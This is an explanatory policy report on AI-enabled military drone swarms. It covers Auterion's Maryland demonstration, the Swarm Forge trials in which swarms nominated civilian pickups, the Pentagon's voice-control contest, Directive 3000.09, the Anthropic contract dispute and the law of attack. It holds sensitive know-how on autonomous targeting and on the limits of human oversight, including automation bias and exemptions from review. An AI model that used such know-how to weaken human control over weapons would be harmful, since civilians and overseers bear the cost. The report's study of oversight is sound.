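
A later demonstration shows the operator's part much more clearly. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of an August article by Katrina Manson of Bloomberg News, describes five quadcopters taking off from a cornfield in Maryland and forming a V. A working British tank from the Cold War stood at the far end of the field. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, had bought it online for just over $100,000.

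The operator zoomed in on the tank in the lead drone's video, picked five patches of pixels on it, flipped up a red safety cover and pressed one button. Each drone then flew the last 200 metres by itself, locked on to its own patch. If the tank had moved, they would have followed it. They hit its side one after another. They carried chalk instead of explosives, so the tank survived, but one of the drones caught fire.

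The operator decided which object to attack, where each drone should hit it and when, but made no further choices after pressing the button. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers 200 metres in eight seconds, and InternetUA's description of the run mentions no way to call the drones back during that time. If a crew member had opened the hatch to surrender after four seconds, the attack would probably have gone ahead. An abort button wouldn't have helped much, because few people could see the hatch open, understand what it meant and react in the four seconds left. The short distance is a better safeguard, because much less can change in eight seconds than in the 80 that some Ukrainian drones may need after locking on from their maximum distance.

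The software in this demonstration did not need to recognise a tank. It only had to track a patch of an image, and it would have tracked a grain auger equally well. Even this tracking can fail. The impacts covered the side of the tank in reddish dust, and any drone still on its way had to keep tracking its patch through the cloud. In a village street, a drone that lost its patch might hit whatever stood next to the target.

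The operator looked at the video once for all five aircraft, which is reasonable when they all attack the same tank. With five separate targets, the operator would need to identify each one, which would take 100 seconds at the 20 seconds per mark assumed in the farmland search. The first target may move off in that time, so a force that wants nearly simultaneous strikes, as in Florida, has a reason to rush the identifications.

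Meier told Bloomberg that a human commander currently checks every target that AI has found and chosen before a drone may strike it. Meier added that the technology can already do all of this without a person, and that whether to use it that way is a political decision Auterion won't take part in. By Meier's count, drones with the company's technology, flying singly, have made 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, hundreds of them using software that helped identify the target. Meier's figures don't include mistakes, and a representative of the Ukrainian armed forces was unable to comment.

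In those hundreds of strikes, the person approving the attack had a different task from the operator in Maryland, who looked at a field and picked out a tank. Someone who sees an object already framed and labelled "tank" only has to agree, and may agree too easily, even if the red cover and the button are the same.

### White pickups outside the boundary

Through its Swarm Forge programme, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is looking for software that proposes targets. It asked companies to bring at least four drones that could carry out a reconnaissance or targeting mission from start to finish. The office's solicitation, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm 'crucible'* (2026), asks for "minimal operator intervention" in controlling the swarm, which would remain under "meaningful human command". These aims are compatible if operators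 use the time they save to check targets. However, DefenseScoop reports no minimum time for such a check and no rule about what the operator must see.

The office also requires swarms to combine drones and software from several suppliers, which could help with false alarms. A second look by another company's drone could be an independent check, unless the suppliers all bought the same model or the same training data.

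The solicitation also asks for a way to change, during a mission, the confidence thresholds and the types of object the software looks for. Suppose a looser threshold raised the share of guns found in the farmland search from 90 to 95 per cent, and the share of harmless objects wrongly marked from 1 to 3 per cent. This would add one real gun and about 200 false alarms to the list, and one officer would need an hour and three quarters to check it instead of 39 minutes. The programme aims to deliver "validated swarm packages" that are ready for units within 90 days, but a test at one threshold is weak evidence about performance at another.

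The office received 133 submissions and chose 25 companies to demonstrate or observe at Camp Blanding from 22 to 26 June (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). The drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups, which were civilian and outside the area of operations, but the human commanders refused. According to InternetUA, a defence official told Bloomberg that the drones had probably fallen back on earlier training to identify white Toyota Hilux pickups in the desert.

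The recognition software mislabelled a harmless vehicle, and the boundary, which doesn't depend on recognition, also failed to stop the drones from nominating it. Perhaps the software applied the boundary only to the drones' own positions, or misjudged where the pickups were. The simplest remedy would be to let drones report objects outside the area but not nominate them for attack.

This is some of the best public evidence that human approval can catch a swarm's mistakes, but the case was fairly easy. The commanders were taking part in a test of this distinction, and they had two reasons to reject a white pickup outside the boundary. A green farm truck inside the boundary would have been harder to judge. The official named no companies. InternetUA gives no totals, so the commanders may have refused three false nominations out of ten or out of 300, and may have approved others.

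The official described the commanders as "on the loop", and said that the drones could find and attack a target autonomously but that a human commander confirmed the choice. Requiring confirmation would normally put the commander *in* the loop. If the commander were only on the loop, the drones could attack an occupied car, such as a white Chevrolet, without confirmation while the commander was busy with another screen.

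The official said Auterion did well in June, but no company could yet do everything the Pentagon needed, so the office expects to combine several suppliers' work. The office planned a third round for September with a harder task, launching several drones from one launcher. Participants were to include Anduril, Lockheed Martin and Palantir.

### A contest for spoken orders

Commanders in DARPA's OFFSET trials directed swarms by picking ready-made tactics in a headset. In January 2026, the Pentagon launched a contest offering up to $100 million for an "orchestrator", software that would let a commander direct a fleet of air, land and sea drones by voice, text or touch. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, runs the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the group's director, wants commanders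 to use "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026).

Companies had 12 days to enter. The contest is a series of "sprints" on increasingly complex parts of the problem, and a company that doesn't complete one is eliminated. No company can join after the first sprint begins. The Decoder reports five phases over six months, starting with software development and ending with real-world tests. NextGen Defense adds that the drones must combine data across the fleet and stay within limits the operator sets.

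The information about the AI companies comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI had partnered with two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected to compete. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) names SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI as competitors. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic submitted a proposal during a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

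The Pentagon has not announced a winner. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the Pentagon said on 19 November it would publish the results when the contest was complete. That was ten months after the launch, so the contest has evidently run longer than the six months first planned.

### "Search that ridge"

Two of Bloomberg's sources said that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' words into digital instructions, and would have no part in swarm operation, weapons integration or targeting authority. This does limit its role, but less than it sounds, because translating an order involves settling what it means. For example, a commander with both camera drones and armed drones might look at a map and say, "Search that ridge, but stay west of the road."

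| Part of the order | A possible misreading | What the commander should see before launch |
|---|---|---|
| "That ridge" | The next ridge along, or the far slope with a village on it | The outline of the search area on the map |
| "Search" | Find targets and attack them | "Look and report only", with a list of the drones assigned and any weapons they carry |
| "West of the road" | East of the road, or no limit at all because engine noise drowned out the words | The road as a line that the drones may not cross |
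| Nothing about time | Keep searching until the batteries run low | A start and an end time |

Misreading a search order is usually harmless if the drones carry only cameras. They photograph the wrong ridge, and the commander sends them out again. It can still cause harm later if the commander takes an empty list to mean that the right ridge is clear. With armed drones, the second row of the table is the dangerous one, because misreading one verb could turn reconnaissance into an attack.

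The software has to confirm an order in a different form, as an outline, a time and a list of permitted actions, so that the operator can see any misunderstanding. Repeating the words would not catch most of these errors, because "Searching that ridge" sounds right whichever ridge the software has selected. Krishnan and Ting (2026), in *Drone-Megaddon 2026*, describe an interface they first presented in 2014, in which the user selects drones and then gives them a command, as in a strategy video game. The same sequence would work for speech, with the confirmation between choosing the drones and sending them off.

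Suppose the software misreads one order in 50 and a commander gives 50 orders a day. Without a confirmation step, the swarm carries out one wrong order a day. If the commander spends five seconds checking each order and catches nine misreadings in ten, the swarm carries out one wrong order every ten days. The checks take about four minutes a day, which seems well worth the time.

Because 49 of every 50 confirmations are correct, the commander may soon start tapping "yes" without looking, a problem known as automation bias. It would make sense to keep the full check for orders that expand the area, extend the time or involve armed drones, and to let the rest through with a brief display. The software could also prevent any spoken order from releasing a weapon. The operator in Maryland had to lift a cover and press a button, which a misheard order could not do.

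Donovan said that the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why", and in the same statement called for effects at "increased speed and tempo". An outline on a map shows a commander what the swarm is doing with little delay. It is harder to understand why the swarm has left one end of the ridge unsearched, and a commander in a hurry will be tempted not to ask.

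### From Replicator to a four-star headquarters

The organisation behind this work has changed almost every few months. In 2023, the Pentagon announced Replicator, an effort to quickly field thousands of cheap, expendable drones to counter China. Replicator missed an important delivery goal in August 2025, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026). The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which operates under US Special Operations Command, then took over part of the work. Defense One calls this change essentially a rebranding.

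By May 2026, the Pentagon was asking for about $54 billion for autonomous warfare, 540 times the prize for the voice contest, according to Defense Security Monitor, a defence analysis blog. Few of the public details about Swarm Forge or the orchestrator suggest that the software is ready for purchases on that scale, though much of the money could go to drones that a person flies or supervises one at a time.

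In early July, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single, direct-reporting manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September, he announced a new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). The idea already had support in Congress. *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reported in June that the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill proposed a robot warfare command under a four-star general.

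Combatant commands direct forces in a region or for a particular kind of task, and mostly rely on the Army, Navy and other services to recruit, train and equip those forces. The new command would have "service-like authorities". Hegseth said it would "fuse procurement with operations at scale" and move decisions and money closer to front-line units, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would also set up a component of the command. The services are already going ahead with their own work. In November, the US Army held a live-fire demonstration in Germany that combined coordinated drone strikes with ground robots and existing missiles, according to Singsit (2026), in *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground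 vehicles in Germany*.

A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Its leaders are Owen West, who is on leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief petty officer. On 30 November they issued a timetable, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The team was to send guidance to the armed forces by 4 December. It must confer with Congress about the command's powers by 31 December and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

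The memo describes the command's mission as building and sustaining cheap unmanned forces quickly, adapting them, and "winning the cost exchange", which means spending less on each attack than the enemy loses. The passages Vincent quotes don't mention checking targets or protecting civilians. A one-page memo about deadlines wouldn't normally contain targeting rules, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons would still apply to the command unless the Pentagon changed it. But the mission indicates what the commander's superiors will measure, and cost per target is much easier to measure than mistaken identifications.

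It is also unclear whether the new commander would order attacks or mainly supply swarms to other commands that do. If another command orders the attack, its officers must verify targets with software they did not choose or test. If the new command both supplies the swarms and orders the attacks, it will at least know the software's weaknesses.

### What Congress and the testers can do

Congress has considerable power over the command. Creating a new combatant command requires legislation, according to Vincent, and Congress must also fund it. The start-up funds are supposed to come from a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the bill's passage is in doubt.

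According to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if no legislation comes. Hegseth could therefore use existing powers to set up much of the organisation before any vote. Delegation wouldn't give the command money that Congress hasn't approved, or powers that Hegseth doesn't have, so lawmakers would keep their strongest means of influence. But they would be bargaining over a headquarters that already had staff, a commander and programmes in progress.

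Members of Congress who want the command could approve it on the condition that the Pentagon reports each year how many targets swarms nominated, how many nominations people refused and how many attacks hit the wrong object. The Pentagon could give these figures to the armed services committees in secret. Without them, a committee that approves $54 billion will know very little about how often the drones pick out the wrong target.

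Independent testing is the other main check. The Pentagon has long had a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who doesn't answer to the offices that buy weapons and whose reports on major programmes also go to Congress. This arrangement suits a swarm less well than a fighter jet, which keeps roughly the same design through years of trials. A swarm's supplier can replace its recognition model in an afternoon, and small purchases of cheap drones may never count as a major programme.

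Swarm Forge's own tests are fast enough to keep up, and they let soldiers try the software, which is how the error with the pickups came to light. But the office that runs the tests must also get swarms to units quickly. The public knows about the error only because an official spoke to a journalist anonymously. An official with a deadline, or a company that could lose a contract, might well have kept quiet about it.

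The new command would worsen this conflict of interest, though it could also get mistakes corrected faster. Because it would both buy and use swarms, its own crews would report mistakes to it, and it could demand a corrected model within days, where a service's purchasing office might take months. But the people who chose the software, the people who need it for an operation and the people who judge whether it is fixed could all answer to the same general. A small outside team would remove much of the problem. It could keep a few hundred pictures of white civilian pickups that no supplier has seen, test each corrected model on them and send the results to Congress and the command at the same time.

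## The Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is a Pentagon policy, not a law, so the Department of Defense can change it without a vote in Congress. *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced a 2012 policy with the same name. It allows weapons that choose their own targets, provided they pass testing and, in most cases, a review by senior officials. It does not cover unarmed drones, even when their reports determine where artillery fires.

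The 2023 rewrite expanded the policy from 15 pages to 24. According to Breaking Defense, it added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits on developing such weapons.

### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense classifies a weapon by whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the targets. It uses the common definition of an autonomous weapon system, which is a weapon that can select and attack targets by itself once activated. Such a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to attack only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

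In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, control when the weapon fires and steer the final approach, as long as the operator decides what to attack. A specific target group must be a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than a type of target, such as a model of tank. An operator who tells a swarm to attack any howitzer in a wood hasn't selected a target in the directive's sense, so the swarm is autonomous.

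The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they *can* do and semi-autonomous weapons by what their designers *intend*, which makes some drones hard to classify. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones. They can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack. The directive partly addresses this problem. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the same review as a fully autonomous one, and commanders may not use a semi-autonomous weapon autonomously without specific approval. A weapon is harder to deal with when its software includes an autonomous ability that nobody officially intends to use.

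### The missing "human in the loop"

The directive does not require a human in the loop, though many people, including senior officers, believe it does. In CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, Gregory Allen quotes an army colonel and a four-star general who made this mistake in 2021. Allen notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. The colonel, who worked on defences against drones, thought the policy forbade some uses of autonomy that it in fact exempted from senior review.

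The 2023 version didn't add a requirement for a human in the loop, but some people still believe the directive contains one. In June 2026, a defence official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". A member of Congress who believed this might see no need for a law requiring it.

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon.

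This flexibility makes sense because a ship's crew under attack by a dozen missiles can't approve every shot, and a rule requiring them to try would get them killed. A commander who releases a swarm over a wood for five minutes, knowing what is there and how the software behaves, may also be exercising real judgement. But the phrase sets no minimum, so a unit can't tell from it whether an officer needs a cropped still and twenty seconds or live video and ten minutes. The directive requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback on the system's status, but a display could show "howitzer, three sightings" without the pictures and still meet that standard.

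### What testers must look for

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. The Department of Defense also requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is especially relevant to a swarm whose drones react to one another. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator, so a drone that has lost its radio link would have to break off. The rule doesn't forbid the Ukrainian type of drone that continues its attack after losing contact, provided the drone stays within those limits.

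The directive sets no acceptable rate of error. Its stated aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it leaves officials to set minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. A single threshold for every weapon would make little sense, since a false alarm over open sea is much less dangerous than one beside a village. But without a published threshold for each weapon, outsiders can't tell whether software would pass if 85 per cent of its marks were wrong, as in the farmland search.

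The 2012 version did not resolve how to handle retraining. Allen warned in 2022 that repeating the senior review after every software update could make an already formidable barrier insurmountable. He suggested that officials approve the procedure for collecting new data and testing updates, much as car industry regulators do. The 2023 text requires tests of any change made after a weapon's first operational trials, with automated tools where feasible. It requires a new senior review only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved. Because the comparison is with the approved version rather than the most recent one, many small updates can add up to a substantial difference, so someone has to track their cumulative effect.

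An October report by GAO, Congress's watchdog, found that the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, didn't always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects GAO surveyed included target recognition and a way to see through camouflage. These lapses are worrying because the directive makes AI in weapons subject to the department's responsible-AI policy, but they don't establish that any weapon skipped the directive's own tests.

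### Two approvals, four exemptions and a waiver

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials must verify, among other things, that realistic tests have taken place, that operators have adequate training and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

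Fielding means operational use, regardless of how the Pentagon bought the weapon. It includes sending a prototype to war but not flying one in an experiment. The Swarm Forge trials in Florida therefore didn't need approval for fielding, but an autonomous swarm from those trials would need that approval before a unit could use it in an operation.

The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from this senior review:

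- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The two exemptions for defence cover attacks on equipment, not people. The exemption for defending drones could still matter a great deal for swarms. Suppose an armed drone escorts the quadcopters over the farmland and attacks an air-defence vehicle that might shoot them down. A programme manager could argue that this is defence, and so exempt. Unlike the exemption for bases and crewed vehicles, the one for drones isn't explicitly limited to defence against sudden or massed attacks, though the Pentagon may interpret it more strictly.

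In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The military must still test the weapon, check its legality and allow for human judgement, but three senior officials no longer have to confirm that all this was done well. A swarm wanted urgently at the front is a likely candidate for a waiver, and its recognition software may have had little testing in that terrain.

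Outsiders know little about how often the Pentagon conducts or waives these reviews. Allen wrote in 2022 that no part of the department had tried to get a weapon through the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon after the directive was rewritten. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers, and pointed out that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

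Congress now requires the defence secretary to report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* added a requirement to notify lawmakers of waivers. The reports and notices go to congressional committees, so the public still has no count of approvals or waivers.

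### Three swarms over the farmland

The same group of quadcopters can fall into any of the directive's categories, depending on what it carries and when a person chooses the target.

| Design | Category | Testing under the directive | Senior review | Last human choice of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed swarm that only reports | Outside the directive | None | None | The officer who orders the artillery to fire |
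| Armed swarm whose operator marks each target | Semi-autonomous | Required | None, if it has no autonomous mode | The operator, who marks a particular object |
| Armed swarm that finds and attacks targets in a zone | Autonomous | Required | Twice, unless exempt or waived | The commander, who sets the zone and types of target |

The exclusion of unarmed drones is understandable in a policy about the use of force, since three of the Pentagon's most senior officials shouldn't have to review every camera drone. But it oddly makes the testing rules for recognition software depend on whether the drone carrying it is armed. If armed quadcopters carry the software that produced 18 correct marks and 100 false ones, the directive's testing duties apply, because pointing out possible targets is one of the functions it lists for semi-autonomous weapons. If unarmed quadcopters carry the same software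 and a howitzer does the shooting, the auger by the barn is in the same danger. The Pentagon's general AI policies and the law on attacks still apply in that case, but the directive's requirement for realistic tests against a deceptive enemy does not.

The case would be harder if the swarm were connected directly to the howitzer, with no officer in between, because the two together could select and engage targets without an operator. The sensible reading is that they form one autonomous weapon system. However, the directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary, and if separate offices bought the drones and the howitzer, each could argue that its own product didn't need a review.

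A swarm is semi-autonomous if its operator marks each target, as in the Maryland demonstration, where an operator picked five patches on a tank. It falls in this category whether the operator studies each target for ten minutes or approves it after two seconds. The directive's text exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review, contrary to the Congressional Research Service's primer. Pentagon purchasing rules must require the responsible office to document why a weapon qualifies for the exemption, so investigators should at least be able to find out who decided that it qualified.

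The swarm released into a zone is autonomous even if a supervisor can abort its mission. The swarm in the Florida trials was semi-autonomous, and needed no senior signatures, if commanders had to confirm each target. If they could only intervene, it was autonomous and would need three senior signatures before formal development and three more before it could be used in war.

### When the chosen tanks scatter

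The boundary between the last two designs can also shift during a mission. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm against a particular formation of tanks, spotted 20 minutes earlier. That formation is a specific target group, so the swarm takes off as a semi-autonomous weapon. By the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one.

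A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour can travel ten kilometres in 20 minutes. By then, the selected tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres, which could also contain tanks that nobody selected and perhaps tractors. Unless the swarm had tracked each tank continuously, its software could only search for objects that resemble tanks. The swarm would in practice be attacking a type of object within a zone, which the directive treats as autonomous.

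Just Security asks the Pentagon to clarify how tightly bounded a target group must be. One workable rule would cancel a selection when the swarm loses track of the group and require an operator to look again. This would sometimes let the tanks escape. The directive already comes close to such a rule by requiring the weapon to break off or seek new input when it can't act as the commander intended. But a commander might well have intended the swarm to chase the tanks, in which case that requirement wouldn't apply.

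### Whether the software is the weapon

In *Defining Autonomy*, written for CSIS, Bondar and Mande propose a much larger change. They argue that the directive's definition has always concerned the human role, not what a weapon is made of. They expect that coordination software will soon select targets and send drones to attack them without an operator. The decision to kill would then be made in the software, while reviewers would still be examining the drones. They would therefore extend the definition to any "agent" that can select and engage targets by itself, whether it is inside a munition or directing one from elsewhere.

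The argument for reviewing software separately is persuasive when the software directs an attack from start to finish. A single program might control drones from a dozen suppliers, and testing each drone separately would reveal little about how the program chooses targets. Requiring a separate software review would also settle whether a swarm connected directly to a gun needs one, because the rule would cover the software linking them.

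But the same paper also says that any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction" would fall within the directive. Read literally, this could include a program that translates intercepted phone calls or one that searches satellite photographs for buried launchpads, since either can contribute to a strike. Senior officials couldn't examine hundreds of intelligence tools with the care they are supposed to give an armed swarm. They would have to rush the reviews or hold up useful tools, some of which help analysts avoid hitting civilians. The proposed definition is narrower and would exclude a translation program, which doesn't engage anything. The Pentagon would do better to adopt that definition without the sentence about kills.

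Just Security prefers to update the existing definitions, which it considers mostly sound. But the article finds it unclear where they would place systems for "agentic warfare", the company Scale AI's term for AI that plans and carries out multistep tasks and proposes courses of action to commanders. Both proposals would have the Pentagon decide how the directive treats software that isn't attached to any one weapon, and they differ mainly over whether to call that software a weapon.

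Neither fully covers software that proposes a target for a person to approve. The narrow definition excludes it because a human still selects the target, yet most of the errors in the farmland search arise at this stage. The war in Iran offers a real example of the danger of bad targeting information. According to NOTUS, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labelled as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. It isn't established that AI caused the mistake, and it could have happened without a weapon that chooses its own targets.

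A better dividing line might be target nomination. Software that nominates particular objects or people for attack would have to meet the directive's testing requirements, including tests on scenes with no targets, whether or not it runs on an armed drone. Systems that attack without a person selecting the target would still need senior review. The unarmed swarm over the farmland would need testing but not approval from under secretaries, and the translation program would need neither. Some tools would still be hard to classify, such as one that ranks villages by suspicious activity but names no target.

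In June, NOTUS reported that the Senate's draft of this year's defence bill, which had not yet reached the floor, would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". That would apply the directive's central phrase to planning software without calling the software a weapon. It would also keep the phrase's main weakness, because the draft didn't specify what the judgement should involve.

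### The revision due in September

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the use of AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. It doesn't specify how the directive's definitions, senior review or standard of human judgement should change.

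The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon had not published a revised directive by early December, so the January 2023 text remains the latest available version. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished a revision without publishing it. If it has finished one, the law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of the change within 30 days and explain the reasons. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the new guidance on military AI may never become public.

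The short deadline worried some lawmakers. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the scope for human judgement. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology can be out of date six months later, which is a fair argument for yearly reviews. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 rewrite at the Pentagon and co-wrote the paper on the automation bias experiments, was less concerned about the revision. He trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but thinks Congress could usefully write into law the human role in decisions about force.

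Horowitz is probably right that officers don't want weapons that miss. But the military's interest in reliability is weaker where a mistake mostly harms other people, and it competes with the new command's interest in speed and low cost. A yearly review could help if it drew on the previous year's record of mistaken nominations. If it only adjusted the text to match what suppliers had begun to sell, the safeguards could weaken a little every year.

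### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

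Pentagon policy allows autonomous weapons after a review, and the review can be waived, so "any lawful use" includes them. Anthropic's limit on such weapons would have changed nothing if the directive required a human in the loop, as many people mistakenly believe it does. For a supplier, the directive is also a poor substitute for a contract, because the customer can rewrite it.

The Pentagon's side has a strong argument about authority. A defence official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command. Elected leaders and courts can hold those people to account, but voters can't remove a company's chief executive. The White House also wants troops to have "full confidence that those tools will be available when they matter most", and a commander can't plan an operation around software whose supplier might object halfway through.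 For similar reasons, CSIS wants the government to own the software that coordinates its drones.

The case for limits like Anthropic's is mainly about reliability. A supplier often knows better than its customer where a model fails, and a general-purpose model that summarises reports well may be bad at telling a howitzer from an auger. Mistakes could kill soldiers as well as civilians. A company may also reasonably refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, as a maker of aircraft parts might. A company that sets such limits can still seek military work. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic submitted a proposal to the Pentagon's contest for voice control of drone swarms during the dispute.

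If the issue is reliability, tests could in principle resolve it, and a permanent ban would remain after the reason for it was gone. The disagreement is then over who decides that a model is reliable enough, and the Pentagon wants its own officials to decide. A contractual limit gives the supplier a veto, which protects against a rushed approval but also lets a private company block a use that Congress and the courts would accept. Unlike Anthropic, Auterion, whose software guided the drones in Florida, leaves politicians to decide whether to remove human approval.

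The June memorandum strongly supports the government's position. It orders agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable it, or materially change it without federal knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White House.

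The bar clearly rules out a remote off switch, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that the supplier has trained to refuse certain requests. Such a model works as delivered and nobody disables it, but a commander whose request it refuses may feel that the company has prevented its use. A written promise by the Pentagon not to use a model in autonomous weapons differs from both because it gives the supplier a legal claim but no technical means of enforcing it.

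Part of this rule is good for oversight. If a supplier could change a swarm's recognition model without telling anyone, earlier tests would no longer apply to the software in use. But the rule can also delay the fix when the supplier is the first to discover a dangerous fault. If a company learns that its latest model marks white pickups as military vehicles, the memorandum allows it to warn the Pentagon, but it can't withdraw or correct the model until the Pentagon approves. The revised directive could require the unit to stop using the model for nominations as soon as the warning arrives, and to resume only when someone outside the unit has checked the model.

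## The law of attack and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

An officer who orders artillery fire because of a swarm's report must follow the law on attacks, even though the American directive doesn't cover the swarm. The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Four of its articles matter most here:

- Article 48 requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only military objectives.
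- Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians, except while they take a direct part in the fighting. It also sets the limit known as proportionality, which rules out an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage.
- Article 57 lists precautions in attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, limit civilian harm and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.
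- Article 36 requires states to review the legality of new weapons.

The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the treaty. But the duty to verify targets is also a rule of customary law, as Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, and customary law binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

### A probable mortar beside a farmhouse

Suppose the swarm over the farmland reports "mortar, two sightings, high confidence" in a farmyard. The reported mortar is 25 metres from the farmhouse, the latest picture is four minutes old, and nobody has seen it fire. The commander could send a small armed drone or call for fire from a howitzer battery.

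A working enemy mortar is a military objective. The farmhouse is a civilian object unless the enemy is using it for military purposes, and the treaty requires a commander who is in doubt to presume that the enemy is not. The same presumption protects people, so the commander can't treat a man crossing the yard as a member of the mortar crew just because he is near the mortar.

Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, divides the duty to verify into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and confirming that the object under attack is the right one. In the farmyard, gathering information might mean asking nearby troops or checking for radio traffic. Assessing reliability means finding out how often the software is right in similar terrain. The legal question is easy whether the tube is an enemy mortar or a drainpipe.

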